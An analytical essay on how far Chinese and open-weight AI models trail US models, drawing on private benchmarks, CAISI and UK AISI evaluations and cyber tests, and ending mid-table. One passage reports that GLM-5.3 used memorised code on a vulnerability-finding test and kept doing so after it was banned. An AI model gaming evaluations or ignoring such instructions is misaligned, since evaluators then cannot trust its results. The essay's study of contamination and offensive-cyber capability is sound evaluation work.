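WeirdML, one of the private tests in the LessWrong analysis, consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. The model writes code for each one and gets five attempts per run, and only the best counts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model had caught up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 11 months after its preview in September 2024. DeepSeek's improved R1, from May 2025, fell short, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only roughly matched DeepSeek.

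In Leech's AIME figures, the same DeepSeek model beat o1 on both the 2024 and 2025 exams. That it scored below o1 on WeirdML could mean that DeepSeek had overfitted to contest mathematics, or that its model was better at mathematics than at machine learning. All of these models are now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about the current lag.

According to a reader's comment on *how far behind are open models*, the latest Chinese model for which METR had estimated a time horizon was Kimi K2, from November 2025. It had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 58 minutes and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a lag of eight or nine months. This is about twice the lag Mozilla derived from METR's data, and it is based on a model much weaker than Kimi K3.

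SimpleBench consists of trick questions about everyday situations, such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high-school students score about 75%, according to Kirgis's *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026). By May 2026, models had risen close to the average human score, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Epoch also suspects that such questions have little practical relevance, because a model working on a larger task would probably catch its own mistakes. Even a large gap between Chinese and other models on SimpleBench would therefore be a poor reason to adjust an estimate of how far Chinese models lag in general.

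### Furniture assembly

Epoch AI built another test from a piece of IKEA furniture at a staff retreat. Staff laid out and labelled the parts, then gave AI models the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step in which each part first appears. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the top models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

The later version has 60 photos from three furniture builds. Epoch AI found that scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. Developers probably did not prepare for this test before Epoch announced it, so the result is useful evidence that open-weight models lag on an unfamiliar task.

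Seven months is a rough figure, though. With 60 photos, a single score has a margin of error of at least ten points, or about two months of progress at the rate Epoch found. The lag could also reflect weaker visual reasoning, which the test measures, rather than overfitting. Distinguishing the two would require comparing this lag with the open models' lag on public visual tests.

### New tests of professional work

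Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, has built several tests of professional work. One of them, DAYJOB: Tax, has 50 assignments on subjects such as individual returns, partnerships and estates, with 1,789 files in total. The agent has to search the client's records, notice problems the client may have missed and produce reliable work. It passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria.

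The table also includes Surge's healthcare and finance versions of DAYJOB, a software test called sudo L7 and a spreadsheet test called GDP.xlsx. All the scores come from Surge AI's *Benchmarks*.

| Model | Tax | Healthcare | Finance | sudo L7 | GDP.xlsx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% | 34.0% | 40.5% | 50.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 31.2% | 36.5% | 32.2% | 23.1% |
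| Grok 4.7 | 5.0% | 27.6% | 26.5% | 12.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% | 28.4% | 37.3% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.2% | 23.6% | 30.5% | 16.1% | 38.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 11.2% | 18.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 4.4% | 11.8% | – | – |
| **Chinese** | | | | | |
| Hy4 Preview | 1.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 1.2% | 6.0% | 12.5% | – | – |
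| GLM-5.3 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0% | 4.8% | 8.8% | 16.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 17.0% | 16.7% | – |

The tax scores are too low to measure the gap. Even Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes only about five of the 50 assignments in a typical run, and GPT-6 Astra passes two or three. The Chinese models average less than one, but so does Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 0.8%. A score of 0% has no finite log-odds. Because the pass mark is strict, a model could also do most of every assignment correctly and still score zero.

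The finance test is more informative, especially about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. On DAYJOB: Finance, K3.1 Pro scored 17%, compared with about 37% for each of the two US models. On sudo L7, it scored 17%, compared with 32% for Fable 5.1 and 31% for Astra. K3.1 Pro trailed Fable 5.1 by 1.03 in log-odds on the first test and 0.86 on the second. Because the models roughly tied on the Intelligence Index, differences in how sharply the tests separate stronger models from weaker ones can't explain gaps this large.

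The finance result also implies a longer lag than the Progress Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind at launch. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first US model on Surge's list to score at least 17%, about four and a half months before Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October. The lag could be longer still, because Surge lists few US models from before June.

This is the strongest sign of an extra loss for a leading Chinese model in these tests, but overfitting is not the only possible cause. The model may be weak at office work, which the indices hardly measure. US developers that buy training data from Surge may also have trained their models on similar tasks. US models' scores vary widely on sudo L7, where Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 both scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On GDP.xlsx, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max came within three points of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

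### Kimi K3's second place on AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase, a private test from Artificial Analysis, also covers long office tasks, but it produced a very different result. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came second with an Elo rating of 1547, behind only Claude Fable 5. K3's rating was 732 points higher than Kimi K2.6's. Under the standard Elo formula, K3 would win about 98.5% of head-to-head comparisons with K2.6.

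K3 did better on AA-Briefcase than on the Intelligence Index, where it was third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gained more over K2.6 on AA-Briefcase than on GDPval-AA, another of the company's office-work tests, where its rating rose by 478 points. If K3 had owed its high index score mainly to overfitting, it should have done worse on the private test. The lag on AA-Briefcase was only 37 days, the time between the releases of Fable 5 and K3.

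Artificial Analysis had to send its tasks to Moonshot's servers because Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights. This happened too late to affect K3's training, but Moonshot may have received some of the tasks earlier if Artificial Analysis tested K2.6 the same way.

The ranking conflicts with Surge's finance test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored twice as high as K3. Scoring methods may explain some of the conflict, since Elo rewards work that is better overall, whereas DAYJOB fails work that misses a few requirements. K3 again did well in Surge's Antidote test, where doctors, lawyers and engineers judge answers to everyday questions. Its rating of 1077 was 22 points below Fable 5's and 50 above GPT-5.6 Sol's.

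### Reading company reports

Chinese models also did well on Financial Touchstone, a test of reading annual reports. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about reports from 495 companies. The questions ask for facts such as revenue growth, cash flows and business segments. A search program finds five passages from the report, and every model gets the same five.

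Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 86.7%, Kimi K2.6 with 83.5% and GLM-5 with 82.0%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than these four. These figures exclude questions where the search failed to find the necessary information. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, about two and a half months after Opus 4.6.

Spörer kept the reports, questions and answers off the public web until the benchmark's release in late 2025, but models trained after that could have seen them. To check for this, he looked at 575 questions for which the search had failed. A model that had memorised the answers should still have got many of these right. Overall, the models answered 12% correctly, but Kimi K2.6, ERNIE 5.1, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max answered 20% to 29%. Spörer could not rule out a leak, but those four may have made better use of incomplete passages, and they were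 also graded by Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.6.

GLM-5's fourth place is more secure, because the model was not one of those four and had the same grader as the top two. That grader was a Claude model, which might have favoured Claude's answers. GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by 0.5 in log-odds on the annual reports and by 3.8 on ARC-AGI-2. Most of the questions in both tests were unavailable to developers, so secrecy can't explain why the second gap was seven times the first. The tests measure different skills, and US developers' preparation for ARC puzzles may have widened the gap on ARC-AGI-2.

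## General capability evaluations by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied about two. The difference looks like a sign of overfitting, because CAISI's tests included some that DeepSeek could not have downloaded. But the results don't show that Chinese models are more overfitted than US ones, because a small US model, GPT-5.4 mini, lost as much ground as DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's held-out coding test.

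### CAISI's mandate and first reports

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, was originally the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its present name in June 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI systems, the state of international competition, and the security risks of what the government calls adversaries' AI.

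The first of these evaluations, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 tested performance and the rest covered areas such as security and censorship. It reports that the best US model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every test. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

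CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The table leaves out the cyber tests and one multilingual knowledge test. SMT 2025 uses problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, and OTIS-AIME 2025 is a mock version of the AIME.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
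|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 83.8% | 79.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 86.2% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% |

Kimi beat Claude Opus 4 by 18 points on the mock AIME but trailed it by more than 10 points on SWE-bench Verified. Both tests are public, so a Chinese model can look much weaker at software work than at exam questions even when none of the questions are secret.

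### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

CAISI reported results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. CAISI describes two of them as held-out: the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, which CAISI built itself. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works.

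The next table gives the results outside cyber. FrontierScience is OpenAI's set of olympiad and research-style science problems, and PUMaC is Princeton's mathematics competition.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
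| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| **Not public** | | | | |
| PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI placed it close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The six-month difference doesn't measure the effect of overfitting, because the two estimates come from different tests of different skills.

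CAISI's runs of the public tests mostly agree with what DeepSeek reported. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the six public tests in the table, one point lower on GPQA Diamond and five points lower on SWE-bench Verified. Most of its shortfall came from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, where it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. CAISI later described the cyber test as public, so these three tests were not all secret.

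A chart in CAISI's report exaggerates the contrast because it sets benchmarks that DeepSeek selected against only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 trailed. The eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, so it doesn't have this problem.

### How much the held-out tests count

To combine the scores, CAISI uses a simple form of item response theory, which estimates models' abilities and questions' difficulties together. It uses the formula from Epoch AI's index with every slope set to 1, so the predicted log-odds of a correct answer are the model's ability minus the question's difficulty (θ − d). This assumes that all the tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI converts the abilities to an Elo-style scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260.

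When models answer the same questions, this method ranks them by their weighted total score. CAISI weights the five fields equally, and weights the benchmarks equally within each field. On the nine reported tests, Opus 4.6 scores about 71% and V4 about 63%. ARC-AGI-2, a single set of puzzles, accounts for the largest part of the difference, at 3.4 points. The cyber test adds 2.8 points and PortBench 1.6, and the other six tests roughly cancel out. This calculation is approximate because CAISI's full model used 16 benchmarks.

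V4's score on those puzzles is also uncertain. The ARC Prize Foundation later listed V4 Pro at 61.3%, 15 points above CAISI's figure. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the published scores are only about six points above CAISI's. CAISI and the foundation average results differently, which could explain some of the discrepancy, and they may also have used different settings or versions of V4. Replacing CAISI's 17-point gap between V4 and Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 with the published eight-point gap would shrink V4's overall deficit by about a quarter.

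ARC-AGI-2 is also a poor test of overfitting in this evaluation. CAISI's suite has no public test of the same skill to compare it with, whereas PortBench has a rough public counterpart in SWE-bench Verified. Technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run also left no small US model for comparison.

### GLM-5.2 and later models

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months.

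CAISI disputed Z.ai's coding claim, noting that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The claim also fails on CAISI's run of SWE-bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75%, Opus 4.6 79% and Opus 4.8 87%. Z.ai's more favourable picture must therefore come at least partly from its choice of tests or settings, not only from its lack of access to PortBench.

The drop in the lag from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that Chinese models were catching up. Outside cyber, the two models scored within about two points of each other on all seven tests they both took. GLM-5.2 did better on cyber tasks, which probably raised its overall rating. Its results also left out ARC-AGI-2, the test that had lowered V4's rating the most.

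Many of the remaining tests no longer separate the leading models. Every model in the GLM-5.2 results scored at least 95% on all three mathematics tests and at least 90% on GPQA Diamond. The lag therefore depends mostly on differences in software and cyber task scores.

GLM-5.2 appears to be the latest Chinese model for which CAISI has published a general evaluation. A week after that evaluation, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cyber capabilities. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited which cyber tests the agencies ran. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report that NIST had identified a Z.ai model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. This was probably GLM-5.3, which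 Z.ai announced in August (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The eight-month and six-month estimates therefore provide little evidence about newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The extra loss from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench

The GLM-5.2 report gives more exact scores for both coding tests, with standard errors. The next table adds the rounded scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini from the V4 report. Claude Mythos Preview is a US model that Anthropic did not release to the general public.

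| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 10 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 30 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 | 1.36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 34 | 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26 | 1.48 |

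These SWE-bench scores are unusually low. Vals AI, for example, lists V4 Pro at 96.4%. CAISI attributes such differences mainly to its prompts, its agent program and its limit on how much text a model may process. The low scores help this comparison because models near the maximum score would be hard to tell apart.

Comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 suggests severe overfitting. GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified (1.45 against 1.11) and by 1.6 on PortBench (1.27 against −0.34). GLM-5.2's extra loss on PortBench is therefore about 1.3, more than four times the example threshold of 0.3. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 suggests the opposite.

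| US model compared with GLM-5.2 | US lead on SWE-bench Verified | US lead on PortBench | Extra loss for GLM-5.2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 to 0.6 |

The intervals use CAISI's standard errors and treat the scores as independent. They cover only the uncertainty about these particular models. The average extra loss is about 0.6, but this means little because the result depends heavily on which US model is chosen.

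GPT-5.5 differs from Opus 4.8 as much as it differs from GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench, a swing of 1.3 in log-odds. An analyst might well have taken that swing as proof of overfitting if a Chinese company had made Opus 4.8.

Even if PortBench separates models more widely than SWE-bench Verified, that alone can't explain these results. It would widen every lead in the same proportion, but GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grows almost fivefold while Opus 4.8's doesn't grow at all. Overfitting by GLM-5.2 alone can't explain them either, because GLM-5.2 would then have fallen further behind Opus 4.8 too. Opus 4.8 might be overfitted to SWE-bench Verified about as much as GLM-5.2 is. OpenAI did get an earlier Claude model to quote a programmer's comment from one of the benchmark's official fixes. But the two tests also require different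 skills. Repairing a bug usually means changing a small part of a working program, while PortBench requires writing a whole new one, and GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at that.

### GPT-5.4 mini as a control

A positive result needs a check on whether PortBench separates strong and weak models more sharply than SWE-bench Verified does. GPT-5.4 mini provides that check because it is a weaker US model with almost the same SWE-bench score as the two Chinese models. It trails GPT-5.5 by 0.5 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.6 on PortBench. Its extra loss on PortBench is about 1.2, compared with 1.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 1.3 for GLM-5.2.

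The result is similar when the baseline is Claude Opus 4.6, the leading US model closest to the Chinese ones on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-5.2 lost about 0.5 more than Opus 4.6, and V4 and GPT-5.4 mini each lost about 0.4 more. The two Chinese models therefore lost about as much as GPT-5.4 mini, a US model that started from the same level, so PortBench provides no evidence that they were more overfitted.

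However, this doesn't rule out an effect on the lag. GPT-5.4 mini may itself be overfitted to SWE-bench Verified, and lag estimates compare Chinese models with leading US models, not small ones. If small US models and Chinese models both gained more from preparing for the benchmark than leading US models did, the published lag would still be too short.

The best controls would be GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, because CAISI judged them similar overall to V4 and GLM-5.2. Neither report's results table includes their PortBench scores. If GPT-5.2 scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a PortBench score of about 42% would leave little evidence of extra overfitting in GLM-5.2, while a score of 60% would make the evidence much stronger.

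### Partial credit on PortBench

PortBench scores are harder to interpret than ordinary success rates because CAISI reports the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. A model that rewrites 42% of the tools perfectly and fails completely on the rest would score 42%. So would a model that passes 42% of the cases for every tool, even though none of its programs fully works.

Results on test cases for the same tool are also correlated, because a program that crashes when it starts will fail all of them, even if the fault is in one line. GLM-5.2's low average score could therefore come from a few complete failures or from many small mistakes.

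Log-odds are meant for the chance of success on a question, so the extra loss of 1.3 relative to GPT-5.5 is imprecise. Counting only flawless programs could make it larger or smaller. The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini depends less on the scale, because the mini and the two Chinese models have similar scores on both tests, although counting only flawless programs might separate them.

### The dispute over CAISI's impartiality

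CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its work to secure and advance American leadership in AI. CAISI is also the US industry's main government contact for testing. DeepSeek and Z.ai have a stake too, since they sell the models whose scores they publish.

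CAISI has nevertheless published findings that favour Chinese companies. In May 2026, it reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2. For both V4 and GLM-5.2, it reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond, so it is unlikely that CAISI set the models up badly.

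Lutnick's boast depended on a long lag, but some of the political pressure on CAISI favors a short one. The House Homeland Security Committee, which wants stronger action against Chinese models, used NIST's cyber finding to argue that they are no longer safely six months behind.

These replies make invented or sabotaged scores unlikely, but an evaluator can also introduce bias through its choice of tests. CAISI's advance commitment kept it from choosing benchmarks based on V4's results. But CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software and cyber tasks, so a suite fixed in advance could still have favored US models. Nothing indicates that CAISI chose the tests for this reason, and both skills are important enough to belong in a general evaluation. If CAISI published its tests and their weights before each evaluation, outsiders could check that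 it kept its commitment.

PortBench is harder for outsiders to judge because they can't see its tasks. In May 2026, CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description, but its GLM-5.2 report in July contained only a brief summary, which omits the number of tools and the programming languages covered. CAISI has good reason to keep the tasks secret, but it could publish these details without revealing the tasks, as Truong and colleagues recommend for private benchmarks. The results are some reassurance that the test wasn't designed to favor US models. GPT-5.4 mini scored below both Chinese models, which would be unlikely on such a test.

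CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud servers but used online services to reach the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it sent PortBench tasks to outside systems only when testing US models. As with other unpublished tests, any leak would favour US companies, though there is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on the tasks.

The most serious objection to using CAISI's results to measure overfitting is that they include few held-out tests. Two of the nine tests reported for V4 were held out (ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench), and PortBench was the only non-public capability test in the GLM-5.2 results. The two held-out tests considerably influenced V4's overall rating, but they provide only one rough comparison between public and unseen tests of a similar skill. CAISI could provide a much better comparison by splitting PortBench at random and publishing half of it.

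## Government and independent tests of cyber capability

Most tests of hacking skill put the leading Chinese models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the best US models, close to estimates of their lag in general capability. Cyber tests are a useful check on those estimates because Chinese developers have published few cyber scores and so have had less reason to train for the benchmarks. CAISI notes, for example, that Z.ai reported none for GLM-5.2. If training for popular benchmarks had greatly inflated Chinese models' general scores, the models should trail by much more in cyber. In most tests they don't, although the lag is longer on long tasks.

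Cyber tests became a weaker check on overfitting in August 2026, when Z.ai began to promote the hacking skill of its next model, GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives scores of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests work on real software flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench. Axios reported that Z.ai planned to hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. Z.ai may therefore have chosen its headline tests selectively.

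### Public and unpublished cyber tests

| Test | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Public |
| CTF-Archive | Solve 285 hard capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program | Public |
| UK narrow tasks | Complete 70 short tasks that each need a specific skill | In-house, exposure unclear |
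| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Unpublished |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete 13 multistage attack scenarios | In-house, exposure unclear |

CAISI built CTF-Archive from challenges on a teaching platform and lists it as public, though some commentators have called it private. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures the share of 16 possible achievements that a model reaches on each flaw, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice.

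A new test can also contain familiar material. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the model had found the flaw before it recalled the code. In separate tests, Irregular banned GLM-5.3 from writing out memorised code, but it repeatedly did so. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, but Pogorelec gives no rate for them, so the 80% figure is not evidence that Chinese models benefit more.

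### The UK institute's lag study

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro five attempts each at 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. It rated 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert.

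GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, both overall and at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These matches are loose because, with Miller's illustrative values, a test with 70 tasks and five attempts can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points. However, AISI found the same matches with its full set of 96 tasks when it let models process 20 times as much text.

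AISI tests longer tasks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model at release. V4 Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on this test, compared with AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months.

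AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because one step was beyond its hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

In AISI's internal tests from January to September 2025, open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months. The lag later fell to 4 to 7 months, which suggests that open models were catching up, but AISI warns that they may not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

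AISI also says its setup probably understates slightly what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Correcting for this would shorten the lag. AISI also didn't account for price when it limited how much text a model could process. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

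### Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and the simulated network

The joint assessment by AISI and CAISI compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading US models.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model ran code of its choice | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

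UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 was well below the leading US models but above GLM-5.2. They say they used a mix of public and private tests and describe ExploitBench as public, so The Last Ones must be private. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both, which suggests that its lead on the public test was at least partly real.

The gap of 11.5 steps is hard to convert into a difference in ability. An agent that can't get past one step never attempts the later ones, so a single obstacle can lower its count by many steps. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The first model to do so was Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). K3 reached that milestone only about three months later, but it was much less reliable than the two best US models, which completed six and seven runs out of ten.

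Kimi K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error and reflects only one kind of cyber skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training on another model's outputs) may be a reason for the gap.

Irregular's tests gave a similar ranking. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as considerably more reliable on long tasks than earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of scenarios but never solved a whole one. On the harder FrontierCyber set, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

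### GLM-5.3's jump

In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed that GLM-5.3 had more than doubled the ExploitBench score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). GLM-5.3 scored 52.1%, compared with 32.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.0% for GLM-5.2. It reached the highest level on eight flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one and GLM-5.2 on none. CAISI reported a higher score for GLM-5.3, about 61%, but it counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

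The Japanese institute first measured GLM-5.3 at 3.8%, below GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings, including whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and GLM-5.3's score rose by 48 points. GLM-5.2 gained 3.5 points from the same changes. An evaluator who stopped after the first run could easily have mistaken the low score for evidence that Z.ai's published 54.4% was inflated.

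In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 had scored 41% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview had scored 57%. GLM-5.3 therefore passed GPT-5.5 and came close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reached a similar view. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes the two models as close.

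ExploitBench uses known flaws, so any model may have seen the fixes and published analyses in training. But GLM-5.3's gain carried over to other tests. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Epoch AI also found that it could build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, a browser that doesn't use V8. If Z.ai trained the model for ExploitBench, much of what it learned was useful elsewhere.

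GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular saw closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. Those eight months are only a rough estimate of the lag, because Irregular did not match the two models by score.

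### Epoch's cyber index and other estimates

Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into an index called the Cyber ECI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on this index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

How this lag compares with others depends on the date "earlier" is measured from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 two months before October. AISI counts its lags from a model's release, and a similar count from GLM-5.3's announcement would give a lag of four to five months.

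| Test | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
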